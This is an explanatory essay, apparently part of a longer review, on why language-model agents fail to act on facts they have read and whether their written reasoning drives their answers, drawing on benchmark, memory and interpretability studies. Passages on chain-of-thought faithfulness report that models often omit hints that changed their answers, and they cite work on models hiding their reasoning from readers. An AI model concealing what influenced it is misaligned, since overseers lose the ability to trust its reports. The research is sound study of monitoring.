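All four systems answered about 97% or more of the factual questions correctly. JEV could find the facts, and it made no mistakes when applying the rules to a list of facts, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. Its most common error was to skip the first rule that applied and use a later one whose condition also held. A refund agent would make the same mistake if it skipped an earlier rule about opened software and applied a later one because the customer was within the 30-day limit. JEV's other main error was to act on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules.

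JEV improved greatly when the researchers gave it a summary of its own answers, unlike Carroll's Tortoise, who gained nothing from each new line in the notebook. Irrelevant facts in the same format made JEV's performance slightly worse, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement. Moving the decisive evidence to the end of the history helped somewhat, but only a summary in one place brought JEV close to its score on the facts alone.

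Not all single-pass systems have this difficulty. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly in 99.1% of cases from the history alone. Clef-27B's accuracy rose by 33 points, to 92.4%, when the researchers removed the irrelevant facts.

GPT-6.1 Sol differed in that most of its errors followed a misreading. It chose the wrong action in 86 of the 1,200 states, and had answered all four relevant questions correctly in only 26 of those 86 (30%). On the main benchmark, 85% of its errors followed correct reading, but this was the only experiment where the questions covered everything that mattered. Giving the model its own answers hardly helped, because they repeated its misreadings.

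### Choosing the next step

In an ordinary household task, an agent has no list of rules for getting from the facts to an action, so it has to work out for itself what to do next. On a sample of 2,783 states from the main benchmark, giving systems the correct answers to the factual questions improved accuracy by at most 7 points for all but two systems, and by only 1.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Li and colleagues therefore added other information to 644 household states. JEV chose the right action in 71.6% of them without help. Adding the facts a planner would need, such as where the agent had last seen each object and whether it had cleaned the one it was holding, raised this by 5.3 points. Stating the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance, raised it by 16.3 points, and adding both raised it to 92.9%. When the researchers asked JEV to name the next sub-goal, it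 was right in only 66.8% of the states.

In 41% of its 183 errors on these states, JEV answered every factual question correctly but named the wrong sub-goal. In another 37%, it got the facts and the sub-goal right when asked separately, then chose an action that didn't fit. This second group is the study's best evidence that a system can know what to do and still fail to do it.

GPT-6.1 Sol showed almost the opposite pattern, choosing the right action in 95.3% of the states but giving the expected sub-goal in only 35.2%. It may divide the task into different steps than the benchmark does. Either way, it acted well without naming the expected sub-goal, which fits Ryle's view that people can act intelligently without first considering a suitable proposition.

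Giving an agent more true information can make it choose worse actions. In some states, the agent had found one of the objects it needed but not another. A list of the places it had not yet searched made Gemma-4-31B more likely to keep searching instead of fetching the object it had found, and its accuracy on these states fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

### When one fact changes

Li and colleagues also made pairs of cases from customer-service records. They changed one field in a record so that the policy required a different tool call, much as changing "sealed" to "opened" would change a refund decision. JEV, Clef-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the 374 changed records correctly. The researchers then compared decisions before and after the change in 83 matched cases:

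| System | Changed its tool call when it should |
|---|---|
| Clef-27B | 22% |
| Torchcast-27B | 40% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 41% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% |
| Eikos-27B | 72% |

JEV and Gemma-4-31B scored between Clef-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. These are large failures, because the systems could report the new fact but often acted as though nothing had changed. But all of them choose in a single pass, so the range of 22 to 72% doesn't apply to agents that reason before choosing.

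Clef-27B and Eikos-27B are both further-trained versions of Qwen3.8-27B, but one did much worse than the original and the other did better. They also turn the model's output into a choice in different ways. The results suggest that developers can make an agent much more or less likely to act on a fact it has read, without changing the base model.

The systems did much better when the rules themselves changed. In a simulated cooking game with different rules from the usual ones, Clef-27B followed the stated rules in 99.3% of states, JEV in 93.3% and Gemma-4-31B in 90.3%. This is encouraging for a shop that cuts its limit from 30 days to 14. But the cooking game and the customer-service policies differ in many ways, so we can't conclude that new rules are easier for models to use than new facts.

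### Does reasoning help a model act on its beliefs?

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how well a model's actions fit its own beliefs about a situation. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small map. It saw the whole map before each move and could go up, down, left or right. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

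Their measure combines two estimates. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, estimates how likely the model "thinks" each position is. A second method infers from the model's moves how much it values being in each position. The belief-action gap is the difference between the best available move and the move the model made, judged by these estimates:

gap = (highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

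Suppose the probe assigns an 80% chance to square A and a 20% chance to square B. Moving up leads to a position worth 2 from A but 0 from B, so its expected value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. Moving left leads to a position worth 1 from either square. The gap is therefore 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 if the model moves left, and zero if it moves up.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned. The probe's best guess at the location was the correct square 34.8% of the time before reasoning but only 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

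The value estimates are too weak to support this conclusion firmly. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards; random guessing among the four possible moves would predict 25%. If the estimates are wrong, consistent moves will look inconsistent. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore come from better estimates of the model's values rather than better use of its beliefs.

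The more direct evidence of a gap is limited. Three times, the model chose to move into a wall even though it correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked. The researchers also asked it six factual questions about the map at many points during its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of these cases. In 161 of the changes, the model went from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those it answered all six questions correctly both before and after.

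Okcu and colleagues also showed the model the map for decision A, followed by part of its reasoning from decision B, where it had chosen a different move, and made it answer immediately. Across 396 pairs, the model gave the move from B an average probability of 60 to 67%, compared with 13 to 17% for the move from A. It mostly followed the reasoning from B, even though the map for A was still in its context.

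A refund agent that did this might refuse a refund for a sealed program because its context contained reasoning about someone else's opened one. A person who understood the task would probably notice that the reasoning was about a different order. But the researchers did not let the model reason further and correct itself, so the test does not show that it would miss the mismatch in ordinary use.

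### The right calculation and the wrong button

In the map experiments, the model usually reported facts in one query and chose a move in another. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's 2024 model Gemma2 27B work out what to do and then act in the same answer. The model had 50 button presses to collect as much reward as possible. Each button gave random rewards, and some buttons gave more on average than others.

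A well-known procedure for such problems, called UCB, scores each button by adding a bonus to its average reward so far. The bonus is larger for buttons the player has tried less often. The player presses the button with the highest score, so the bonus leads them to try buttons that might be better than the current favourite. Gemma2 wrote out the procedure, calculated the scores and then chose a button.

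The model worked out which button was right 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%, or 64% according to the paper's introduction) more often than the right one (21%). The model had just written down the right answer, so it did not have to recall it from its weights or piece it together from a long history.

The model had particular trouble exploring. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it performed close to the best possible level. Reinforcement learning also made smaller Gemma2 models explore more and collect more reward. Current reasoning models have had far more training of this kind, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to how often they make the same mistake. The results do show that a model can write down a correct rule and then not act on it.

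### Using rules that the agent has discovered

In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could discover rules and then build something with them. The agents had to light several lamps in the video game Minecraft, either at the same time or in a set order, using electrical circuits made from a material called redstone. A redstone signal weakens with every block it travels and dies out after 15. A component called a repeater restores the signal but also delays it, so an agent that extends one branch of a circuit may have to slow down the others.

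GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded at most about 26% of the time. The researchers then gave Gemini-3-Pro hints about what to find out, such as which way signals flow, but not the answers. Its success rate doubled to 52.5%. A second agent that ran controlled experiments for it raised the rate to 64.0%. Much of the original failure therefore came from not knowing what to investigate.

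Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining 36% of failures to how the agent applies its knowledge, but they define application as whatever their other interventions left unexplained. It could include poor spatial planning, building mistakes and rules that the experiments never uncovered. A tester could measure application failures directly by giving the agent a complete and correct set of rules and counting how often it still built a faulty circuit.

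How an agent records its discoveries also affects how well it can use them. Agents did better when they wrote down each rule with its evidence, its limits and an example than when they wrote free-form summaries. For example, a note that a signal dies out after 15 blocks is more useful if the agent also writes that a repeater resets the count.

### Do agents act on facts saved in memory?

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested what agents do with facts saved from earlier conversations. In one kind of task, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, they revise the amount. In a third session, the agent has to pay the latest amount, which is recorded only in its memory.

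The researchers first used a memory system that searches saved conversations for passages similar to the current request. Across customer-service, IT and personal-assistant tasks, it supplied the latest value in 55 sessions, but GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, acted on that value in only 30 of them. The checking program sometimes missed values the agent used in a different format, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

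This is partly a fault of the memory system, which often supplied the old and new amounts together without showing which was the latest. The agent then picked the old one, averaged them or asked the customer. When the agent received complete transcripts in chronological order, it succeeded in 95 to 100% of the tasks with revised facts. But in tasks that required several remembered facts, it failed to act on at least one of them in up to half of the sessions, even with complete transcripts. JEV had similar trouble using scattered facts together.

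Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, succeeded in only 75% of the revised-refund tasks with complete transcripts. It quoted the remembered amounts but sometimes declined to pay them. It pointed out that the only evidence for the changes was its own messages repeating the customer's claims, and asked for a supervisor's approval. Mishra and Mishra think this was arguably right. The check covered only 50 sessions for each memory system, and Claude Sonnet 5 paid the refunds. Still, the result shows that an agent may fail to act on a fact because it has considered something the test's designers left out.

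*OptionWorld* (2026) studied agents acting as personal assistants that had to keep track of unfinished tasks over many simulated days. In nearly half of their failures, the agents had obtained the main facts in time. Among failures for which the researchers had recorded the inputs, more than a third occurred with those facts still in the agent's input at its last decision. Like the 85% figure, these shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often agents succeeded when they had the facts. The effects of help are more informative. Supplying missing facts turned some failures into successes, while reminders sometimes got an agent to start acting again but not to finish in time.

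*Remember When It Matters* (2026) calls this kind of problem "behavioral state decay", meaning that something the agent has learned, such as why an earlier attempt failed, stops influencing its next decision. The paper proposes fixing this with a separate memory agent that decides when to remind the acting agent of such information.

An agent may also save the wrong thing. According to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that had to keep rewriting their experiences into general lessons did worse than agents that could keep records of individual episodes. If a refund agent turns one exception into the rule "refund customers who complain", it may follow the rule correctly and still make bad decisions.

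### Missing understanding, missing planning or a failure to act?

A system that doesn't understand a set of rules should still make mistakes applying them when it is given a list of the facts. Clef-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Kev-9B fit this description to some extent, because in the experiment with numbered rules they chose the right action only 71 to 87% of the time from the facts alone. JEV made no mistakes with the same list, so it could apply the rules, but it didn't do so reliably when it also had to gather the facts.

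Poor planning better explains many of JEV's household errors, since telling it the next sub-goal helped far more than telling it the facts. Poor planning might also explain some of the Minecraft failures. But on an ability-based account, planning isn't entirely separate from understanding. Someone who knows where the mug and the sink are but can't see that washing the mug comes next doesn't fully understand how to clean a mug.

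Gemma2's button presses are the clearest case of a model failing to act on what it has worked out. A strong habit of choosing familiar rewards is enough to explain them, without any comparison to weakness of will. The cases where a model answers a factual question correctly in one query but acts wrongly in another are less clear. The question directs the model to the relevant fact, so a correct answer shows that the model can find the fact when asked, not that the fact played any part in choosing the action. Similarly, a person might forget an exclusion and say "of course" when reminded.

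The results for GPT-6.1 Sol give the least support for a large gap between reading the facts and acting on them. Most of its errors on the generated rules involved misreading, and many of its other errors were cautious or equally good choices. The strongest evidence of a gap comes from systems that choose in a single pass and from older models. But these results don't establish that reasoning removes the problem, because Li and colleagues tested only one reasoning model and asked it for single decisions, whereas an agent at work must deal with the results of its earlier decisions.

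Engineers can also work around the gap between reading the facts correctly and acting on them. In the experiment with numbered rules, Li and colleagues had a short program take JEV's factual answers and select the action the rules required. The combination was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 79.1% for JEV alone. A shop might reasonably prefer it, but the program, not JEV, would be applying the rules.

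## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Before refusing a refund, an agent built on a reasoning model might write that the program arrived 17 days ago, within the limit, but that the customer has opened it and the policy excludes opened software. These steps justify the refusal, but the model might have refused without them, perhaps because refusals often follow the word "opened" in its training text. Anyone who treats the steps as evidence of understanding needs to know whether they affected the answer.

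### What does reasoning require?

Someone who reasons reaches a conclusion because of certain premises. Those premises may not support the conclusion, since people can reason badly, so philosophers ask what else separates reasoning from one belief merely causing another. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) imagines waking up, remembering that it rained in the night and concluding that the streets are wet. Drawing this conclusion takes little effort, but it is something he consciously does, not a process that goes on in him unnoticed.

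Boghossian's taking condition says that someone who reasons from premises to a conclusion must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. McHugh and Way explain in *Against the Taking Condition* (2016) that "taking" means representing the support in some way, most naturally by believing that it exists. An agent that refuses a refund whenever the software has been opened treats that fact as a reason to refuse. To meet the condition, it would also have to represent the fact as a reason.

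McHugh and Way object that children and animals seem to reason without having the concept of a reason. They also ask where the extra belief comes from. Suppose a detective finds the butler's fingerprints on the weapon and concludes that he did it. Her belief that the fingerprints support this conclusion seems to rest on a general principle about fingerprints. But applying that principle looks like another inference, which would require another belief of the same kind. Treating the belief as an extra premise doesn't help, because that leads back to the regress in Carroll's story of the Tortoise.

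Wright (2012) also concludes that philosophers should drop the condition, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't account for everything people ordinarily know by inference. Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, proposes instead that a theory of inference should explain why it is so odd to say "The program is open, so I refuse the refund, but its being open is no reason to refuse."

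If reasoning requires beliefs, as some accounts hold, and language models have none, then they can't reason, whatever they write. But Millière and Buckner point out that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find such accounts too demanding. Nicholas Shea's distinction between specific links and general rules offers one alternative. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" relies on a link between particular words, whereas a rule such as "if P then Q; P; so Q" works whatever P and Q are about. If reasoning means following general rules like this, a model could do it in its internal activations without writing anything down. Whether models reason is therefore a separate question from whether their written steps produce their answers.

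### Does reason also judge aims?

In a 2026 Aeon essay, which Science and Culture Today quotes at length, the philosopher Sasha Mudd argues that reasoning requires more than good inferences. She follows Immanuel Kant, who thought that we use reason both to find ways to reach a goal and to ask "whether an end is worthy of us in the first place". She contrasts him with David Hume, who thought that reason only serves our desires. In a passage that Moore and Gottlieb quote in *Reasonable preferences*, Hume wrote that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason.

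On Hume's view, an agent that finds the best way to carry out the shop's policy does everything reason can do. On Mudd's view, the agent could also use reason to question whether the policy is fair to a customer who had to open the program to discover that it didn't work. A model can easily write such an objection. But Erasmus University's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* reports Hui's view that a machine by definition cannot give itself laws, as Kant required for moral autonomy, because it always follows rules that someone else imposed.

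If this is true by definition, no experiment can count against it. A tester could still check whether writing an objection to a policy ever changes what the agent does. Even if full rationality includes judging aims, not all reasoning does. Someone adding up a bill is reasoning even if she never asks whether the bill is fair.

### Three claims about the text

A tester could ask the agent afterwards whether the program's being open is a reason to refuse. If it said yes, this would show that it accepts the connection, but not that it refused for that reason. To find out, researchers change the written steps and see whether the answer changes. There are three claims that such experiments can help to separate:

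| Claim | Someone alters a step that matters | Dots replace the steps |
|---|---|---|
| The text is the reasoning | The answer changes to match | The benefit of the text disappears |
| The text aids the reasoning | The answer may change | Some of the benefit may remain |
| The text is decoration | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same |

Different claims may be true of different steps in the same text.

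The results can be hard to interpret. Changing "17 days" to "20 days" shouldn't affect the refusal, since both are within the limit, but changing "opened" to "sealed" should if the model relies on that step. If the model still refuses after the second change, it may have ignored the altered step or checked it against the customer's message, which still says that she opened the program. Models can also rely too much on the written steps, as gpt-oss-20b did when it followed reasoning about a different map.

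### How much does each step matter?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in mathematical reasoning. They altered a step by making small random changes to its numbers. Then they cut the reasoning off after that step, made the model answer, and measured how much the alteration had changed the probability of its original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

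score = ½ × (change with earlier steps intact + change with earlier steps altered)

Suppose the probability of the original answer is 95% with the original step and 93% with an altered version. The step makes little difference, perhaps because an earlier step contains the same information. If the earlier steps are wrong, the probabilities might be 60% with the original step and 20% with the altered one. The step's score is the average of the two differences, ½ × (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less.

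The revised version of the study, which covers models from 2026, found that nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote for a set of competition problems were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps looked like checks. In one example, a model wrote a correct check of its work, but when the researchers altered the earlier numbers, it didn't use the check and gave a wrong answer. In another, the model used the check and recovered the right answer.

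These percentages may be too high. An early step that sets up an equation could be essential to everything that follows and still score close to zero, because if the model can't yet answer at that point, altering the step will hardly change the probability of the final answer. Later steps did score higher on average, which fits this explanation, but they might also matter more.

Zhao and colleagues also deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning. The model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when the researchers removed the highest-scoring ones. So the answer does depend on some of the steps. The low-scoring steps may still have helped the model write the steps that remained.

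A training experiment partly answers this worry. The researchers trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 examples of its own reasoning with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. It then wrote 488 tokens per problem instead of 732 and still got 88% of the problems right. The researchers call this a 66% reduction, but the drop is 33%. At least for this model, about a third of the text was unnecessary, both for reaching the answer and for writing the rest of the reasoning.

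### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group went further and trained models on reasoning that had nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, which a search procedure called A\* can solve. A\* gives each square a score:

f = g + h

g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. For a square 4 steps from the start, with the goal 3 columns and 2 rows away, the score g + h is 4 + 5 = 9. The procedure keeps exploring from the square with the lowest score until it reaches the goal. A trace of the search lists every square it considers. Unlike ordinary written reasoning, a trace has an exact meaning, so a program can check every line.

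The researchers trained small models from scratch, each with about 380 million weights, on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from solutions alone and others from correct traces followed by solutions. A third group learned from the right solutions paired with traces from other mazes. For one type of maze, the results on new mazes were:

| Training data | Mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid trace |
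|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | No trace |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

A model trained on the wrong traces solved 89.1% of the more open, cave-like mazes, compared with 56.2% for one trained on correct traces. Mixing correct and wrong traces gave worse results than using only one kind. Valmeekam and colleagues think performance depends on whether the training data has a consistent pattern, not on whether the traces make sense.

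The experiment is strong evidence that writing something before an answer can help a model even if the text is wrong about the problem. The researchers changed the traces in the training data, not the traces that a trained model had written for the maze in front of it, so Quanta Magazine's description, that the group replaced "a model's correct 'traces'" with irrelevant ones, could give the wrong impression. A model trained on correct traces may still rely on them. When the first such model solved a maze, its trace was valid and led to the same path 97.7% of the time, even though a single illegal operation made a trace invalid. We would expect this if the trace produced the solution, but it doesn't prove that the trace did.

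Correct solutions and valid traces were less closely linked in other tests. One model was trained on fewer examples, none of which needed a very long search. On mazes where A\* needs a longer search than in any of those examples, it solved as few as 16.2%, and about half of its correct solutions had valid traces. Reinforcement learning raised the cave-maze model's success rate from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Training can therefore improve a model's answers while making its written steps less reliable as a guide to reaching them.

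In a position paper that they presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, use these results to argue that researchers should stop calling such text "thinking". They accept that the text improves answers, and suggest that it may work as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that:

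P(correct answer | T and A) > P(correct answer | T)

This formula doesn't require A to make sense to a person. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared A to mumbling to jog your memory. The position paper makes an exception for commands to tools, which must have a meaning outside the model. If a refund agent writes an order number in a database query, the number determines which record comes back, whether or not the sentences before it make sense.

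### Can a model reason over dots?

If the words in a model's written reasoning don't matter, a row of dots might work in their place. In early tests, dots didn't help commercial models. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that small models could learn to use dots to solve problems, but only with special training on reasoning whose parts could run in parallel. On their longer problems, models that also trained on step-by-step reasoning specific to each problem gained nothing from the dots.

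Some large models now benefit from dots without any such training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 small systems of equations, such as:

ab = 51

da = 2ab − 21

What is 3da − 79?

A person might write 102, then 81, then 243, then 164. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer immediately, it was right 31% of the time. Adding dots between the question and the answer raised its accuracy to 61%, and raised Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots before the question did not help, presumably because the model couldn't start on a problem it had not yet read. The effect varies between models. Qwen 3 480B improved only slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

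The model's internal activations at the dots also carried information about the problem. When Brauer and colleagues copied these activations from one problem into another with different numbers, the answer changed in 34.7% of cases, although it became the first problem's answer in only 6.4%. These results are evidence against the claim that the text is always the reasoning, since a row of dots contains no equations, and against the claim that such text never affects the answer, since removing the dots made the answers worse.

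A model that has written "81" can start its next calculation from that number, but a dot gives it nothing to build on because it is the same whatever the model has worked out. Millière and Buckner cite mathematical work showing that writing out the steps lets a model complete long chains of dependent calculations that it couldn't complete in a single pass through the network. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote out its reasoning for the equations, each value appeared in its internal activations just before the model wrote it down, so in this case the text seems to have recorded actual steps of the calculation.

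### Do models mention what influenced them?

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still omit something else that affected it. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. Researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models often did so less than 20% of the time, though the rate was much higher in some settings.

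A tester could do the same with a refund agent. Suppose a customer adds that another employee has already promised her a refund. The agent pays, and mentions only the 30-day limit in its reasoning. If the tester removes the remark and the agent refuses the same request, then the remark influenced the decision and the written reasons were incomplete.

But a model doesn't need to write anything down to use a hint, so such tests are a poor guide to problems that require long calculations. Brauer and colleagues also cite a study by Emmons and others, which found that when a task requires written reasoning, models struggle to hide what they are doing from someone who reads the reasoning, unless they get significant help.

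### The reply from OpenAI, and the problem with summaries

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks the written reasoning matters. After one of the company's reasoning models solved a well-known open problem in mathematics in May 2026, he told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that failures in small, open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones. The maze models, for example, were trained only on mazes, so they had no chance to learn what the words in an argument usually mean.

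Good evidence supports part of Bubeck's view. Models are clearly more accurate when they write out steps, and their accuracy falls quickly when the most important steps are removed. The models trained on invented biographies, for example, could reliably compare two people's university subjects only if they wrote the subjects down first. But Kimi-K2.6's reasoning contains decorative steps, so the problem isn't confined to tiny models. None of this shows that a model reasons as a person would, because text can help a model in ways it doesn't help a reader.

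Bubeck also said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought for its proof, so that anyone could look at it. The company actually released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw reasoning of their models.

Mathematicians can use a summary to check that the proof is correct, and a correct proof is valuable however the model found it. But they can't use it to find out whether the original steps produced the result. The summary may omit dead ends, repetitions and nonsensical passages, and its writers may have added a connection the original lacked. To delete a line of the reasoning and run the model again, outside researchers would need the original text, which they don't have, and a way to make the model continue from the altered version. Researchers can do this with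 open models such as Kimi-K2.6, and companies could do it with their own.

Readers may trust a summary of a model's reasoning too much. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a model's answers with or without its reasoning and couldn't check the answers themselves. Seeing the reasoning, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

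### Do people know their own reasons?

People also give reasons that didn't produce their decisions. In a 1977 paper that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when they explained their choice. A refund agent makes a similar omission when it leaves out the customer's remark about a promise. If this showed that the agent couldn't reason, we would have to say the same of the shoppers.

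However, the shoppers explained their choice afterwards, while a chain of thought comes before the answer. A closer comparison is someone doing long multiplication on paper, who uses each line to work out the next. Her page may also contain repetitions and unnecessary checks, some of which she could cross out without changing her answer. We therefore can't tell whether a 30% share of decorative steps is unusually high without a similar test on people.

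A tester could make the comparison fairer by altering a line of the model's written reasoning and letting the model continue, instead of making it answer at once. A person who relies on written working will either carry the wrong number into the next line or notice the mistake and correct it. A model that did either would be using what it had written. If it did neither and still gave the right answer, it probably didn't use the altered line to reach that answer.

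## What do studies of a model's internal workings show?

As a model processes a text, each unit in its network produces a number, called its activation. Researchers read and alter these numbers to try to find out how the model reaches its answers.

If a look-up table could pass the tests, there is reason to examine a model's internal workings. A refund agent could take its decisions from stored answers, like Block's machine, and under a familiar 30-day limit it would make the same decisions as an agent that counts the days. Finding an internal count of the days would be evidence that the agent could also handle an unfamiliar 23-day limit, and on a model-based account, that count might be part of understanding the policy.

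### Probes and interventions

To look for a piece of information, researchers train a probe on the activations. The simplest kind computes a score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights the probe has learned, and b is a constant. A positive score means the information is present. Suppose a toy probe for "the program is open" uses only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Activations of (3, 2) give 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so the probe outputs "open". Activations of (1, 3) give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it outputs "sealed".

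Researchers need to choose a probe's training examples carefully. For instance, if a probe is meant to detect politicians but the contrasting examples mention no people, it may learn to detect people in general (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is available, and the model may never use it. Millière and Buckner therefore say that an internal state represents something only if it both carries information about that thing and guides what the model does. Researchers test whether a model uses information with interventions, erasing or replacing the information to see whether the output changes. In one experiment, erasing information about whether a subject was singular or plural made a model worse at choosing the matching verb, so the model must have been using that information.

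Interventions can also help explain a mistake. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". If a probe shows that its activations encode a singular subject, and changing them to encode a plural makes the model write "are", the model had probably misrepresented the subject. If the activations already encoded a plural, the error came from a later step. The same test could show whether a refund agent that refuses a sealed program encoded it as opened, or encoded it correctly as sealed but failed to use that information.

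### When would an internal state count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025). The table applies them to a state that supposedly encodes the refund agent's beliefs:

| Condition | What it would require of the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state generally matches the facts that the agent has been given |
| Coherence | If the state marks "the program is open" as true, it marks "the program is not open" as false |
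| Uniformity | The same probe works for software, cosmetics and delivery dates |
| Use | The agent relies on the state when it decides |

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it detects truth, because other features of statements can correlate with truth. In an earlier study, which Millière and Buckner describe, Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods of training probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than guessing on negations of the same statements. They may have learned to detect something like a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. Such a probe would label "Paris is in France" as true, but it might also label "Paris is not in France" as true, because the two sentences are so alike.

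Coherence alone isn't enough either, since Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a model to be roughly coherent without being beliefs. They treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to be partly uniform. A highly uniform representation would be especially useful because researchers could find it using simple facts, then use it to discover what the model believes about subjects where they don't know the answer.

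They acknowledge that some accounts of belief don't require internal representations. On one such account, believing the ice will hold consists in being ready to skate on it, so an agent could have beliefs even if no probe finds them. The four conditions are for researchers who want to locate a belief, so failing to meet them wouldn't prove that a model has no beliefs.

### Did the model know about the hazards it missed?

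Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, reported a large gap between what a model encodes and what it does. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Doctors had judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The model flagged 65 of these, or 45.1%. A probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the first percentage from the second to get a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model "knows" and what it does.

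The two figures measure different things. The 98.2% is an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. If the hazardous cases scored 0.4 and 0.3 and the harmless ones 0.2 and 0.1, the AUROC would be 100%, but a system that raised an alarm only above 0.5 would miss every hazard.

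The share of all cases classified correctly allows a fairer comparison. The probe was right in 96% of cases. The model flagged 65 of the hazards and correctly passed 216 of the 256 harmless cases. It was therefore right in 281 of 400 cases, or 70%, which is 26 points lower than the probe.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed answers that told the care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor. A better program raised the share of hazards counted as flagged from 45.1% to 72.9%. The hazards also included 21 cases about privacy, where a sensible answer might not mention urgent care.

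The probe also had advantages that have little to do with the knowledge stored in the model. It was trained on the doctors' labels, while the model received only a general instruction to look for hazards. One doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only which texts this doctor had written would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe scored 96.4% at the first layer, before the model had done most of its processing, so it may have relied largely on which words appeared.

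Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing Qwen's activations. They added a large multiple of the average difference between its activations for hazards it had caught and for hazards it had missed. This corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but reversed 4 of 65 correct detections. Changing individual features associated with hazards had no effect in any case, but neither did changing random features, so the edits may have been too weak.

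They also tested Steerling-8B, a model whose computations pass through a layer of 33,732 named concepts. The most successful edit to its hazard-related concepts was to switch them off, which should have made the model miss more hazards. This corrected 17 of 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had detected. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones. The edits seem to have disturbed the model without giving it better access to what it knew.

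The researchers conclude that models encode knowledge they don't use, and that current methods can't reliably make them use it. The failed corrections fit this conclusion, but they would also be expected if the probe had found a pattern in the texts that didn't affect the model's decisions. The probe would still be detecting information that the model doesn't use, but it would be odd to call that information the model's knowledge of the hazard.

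### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz think that other studies do show forms of understanding. They build on the common view that understanding means seeing connections, and distinguish three levels:

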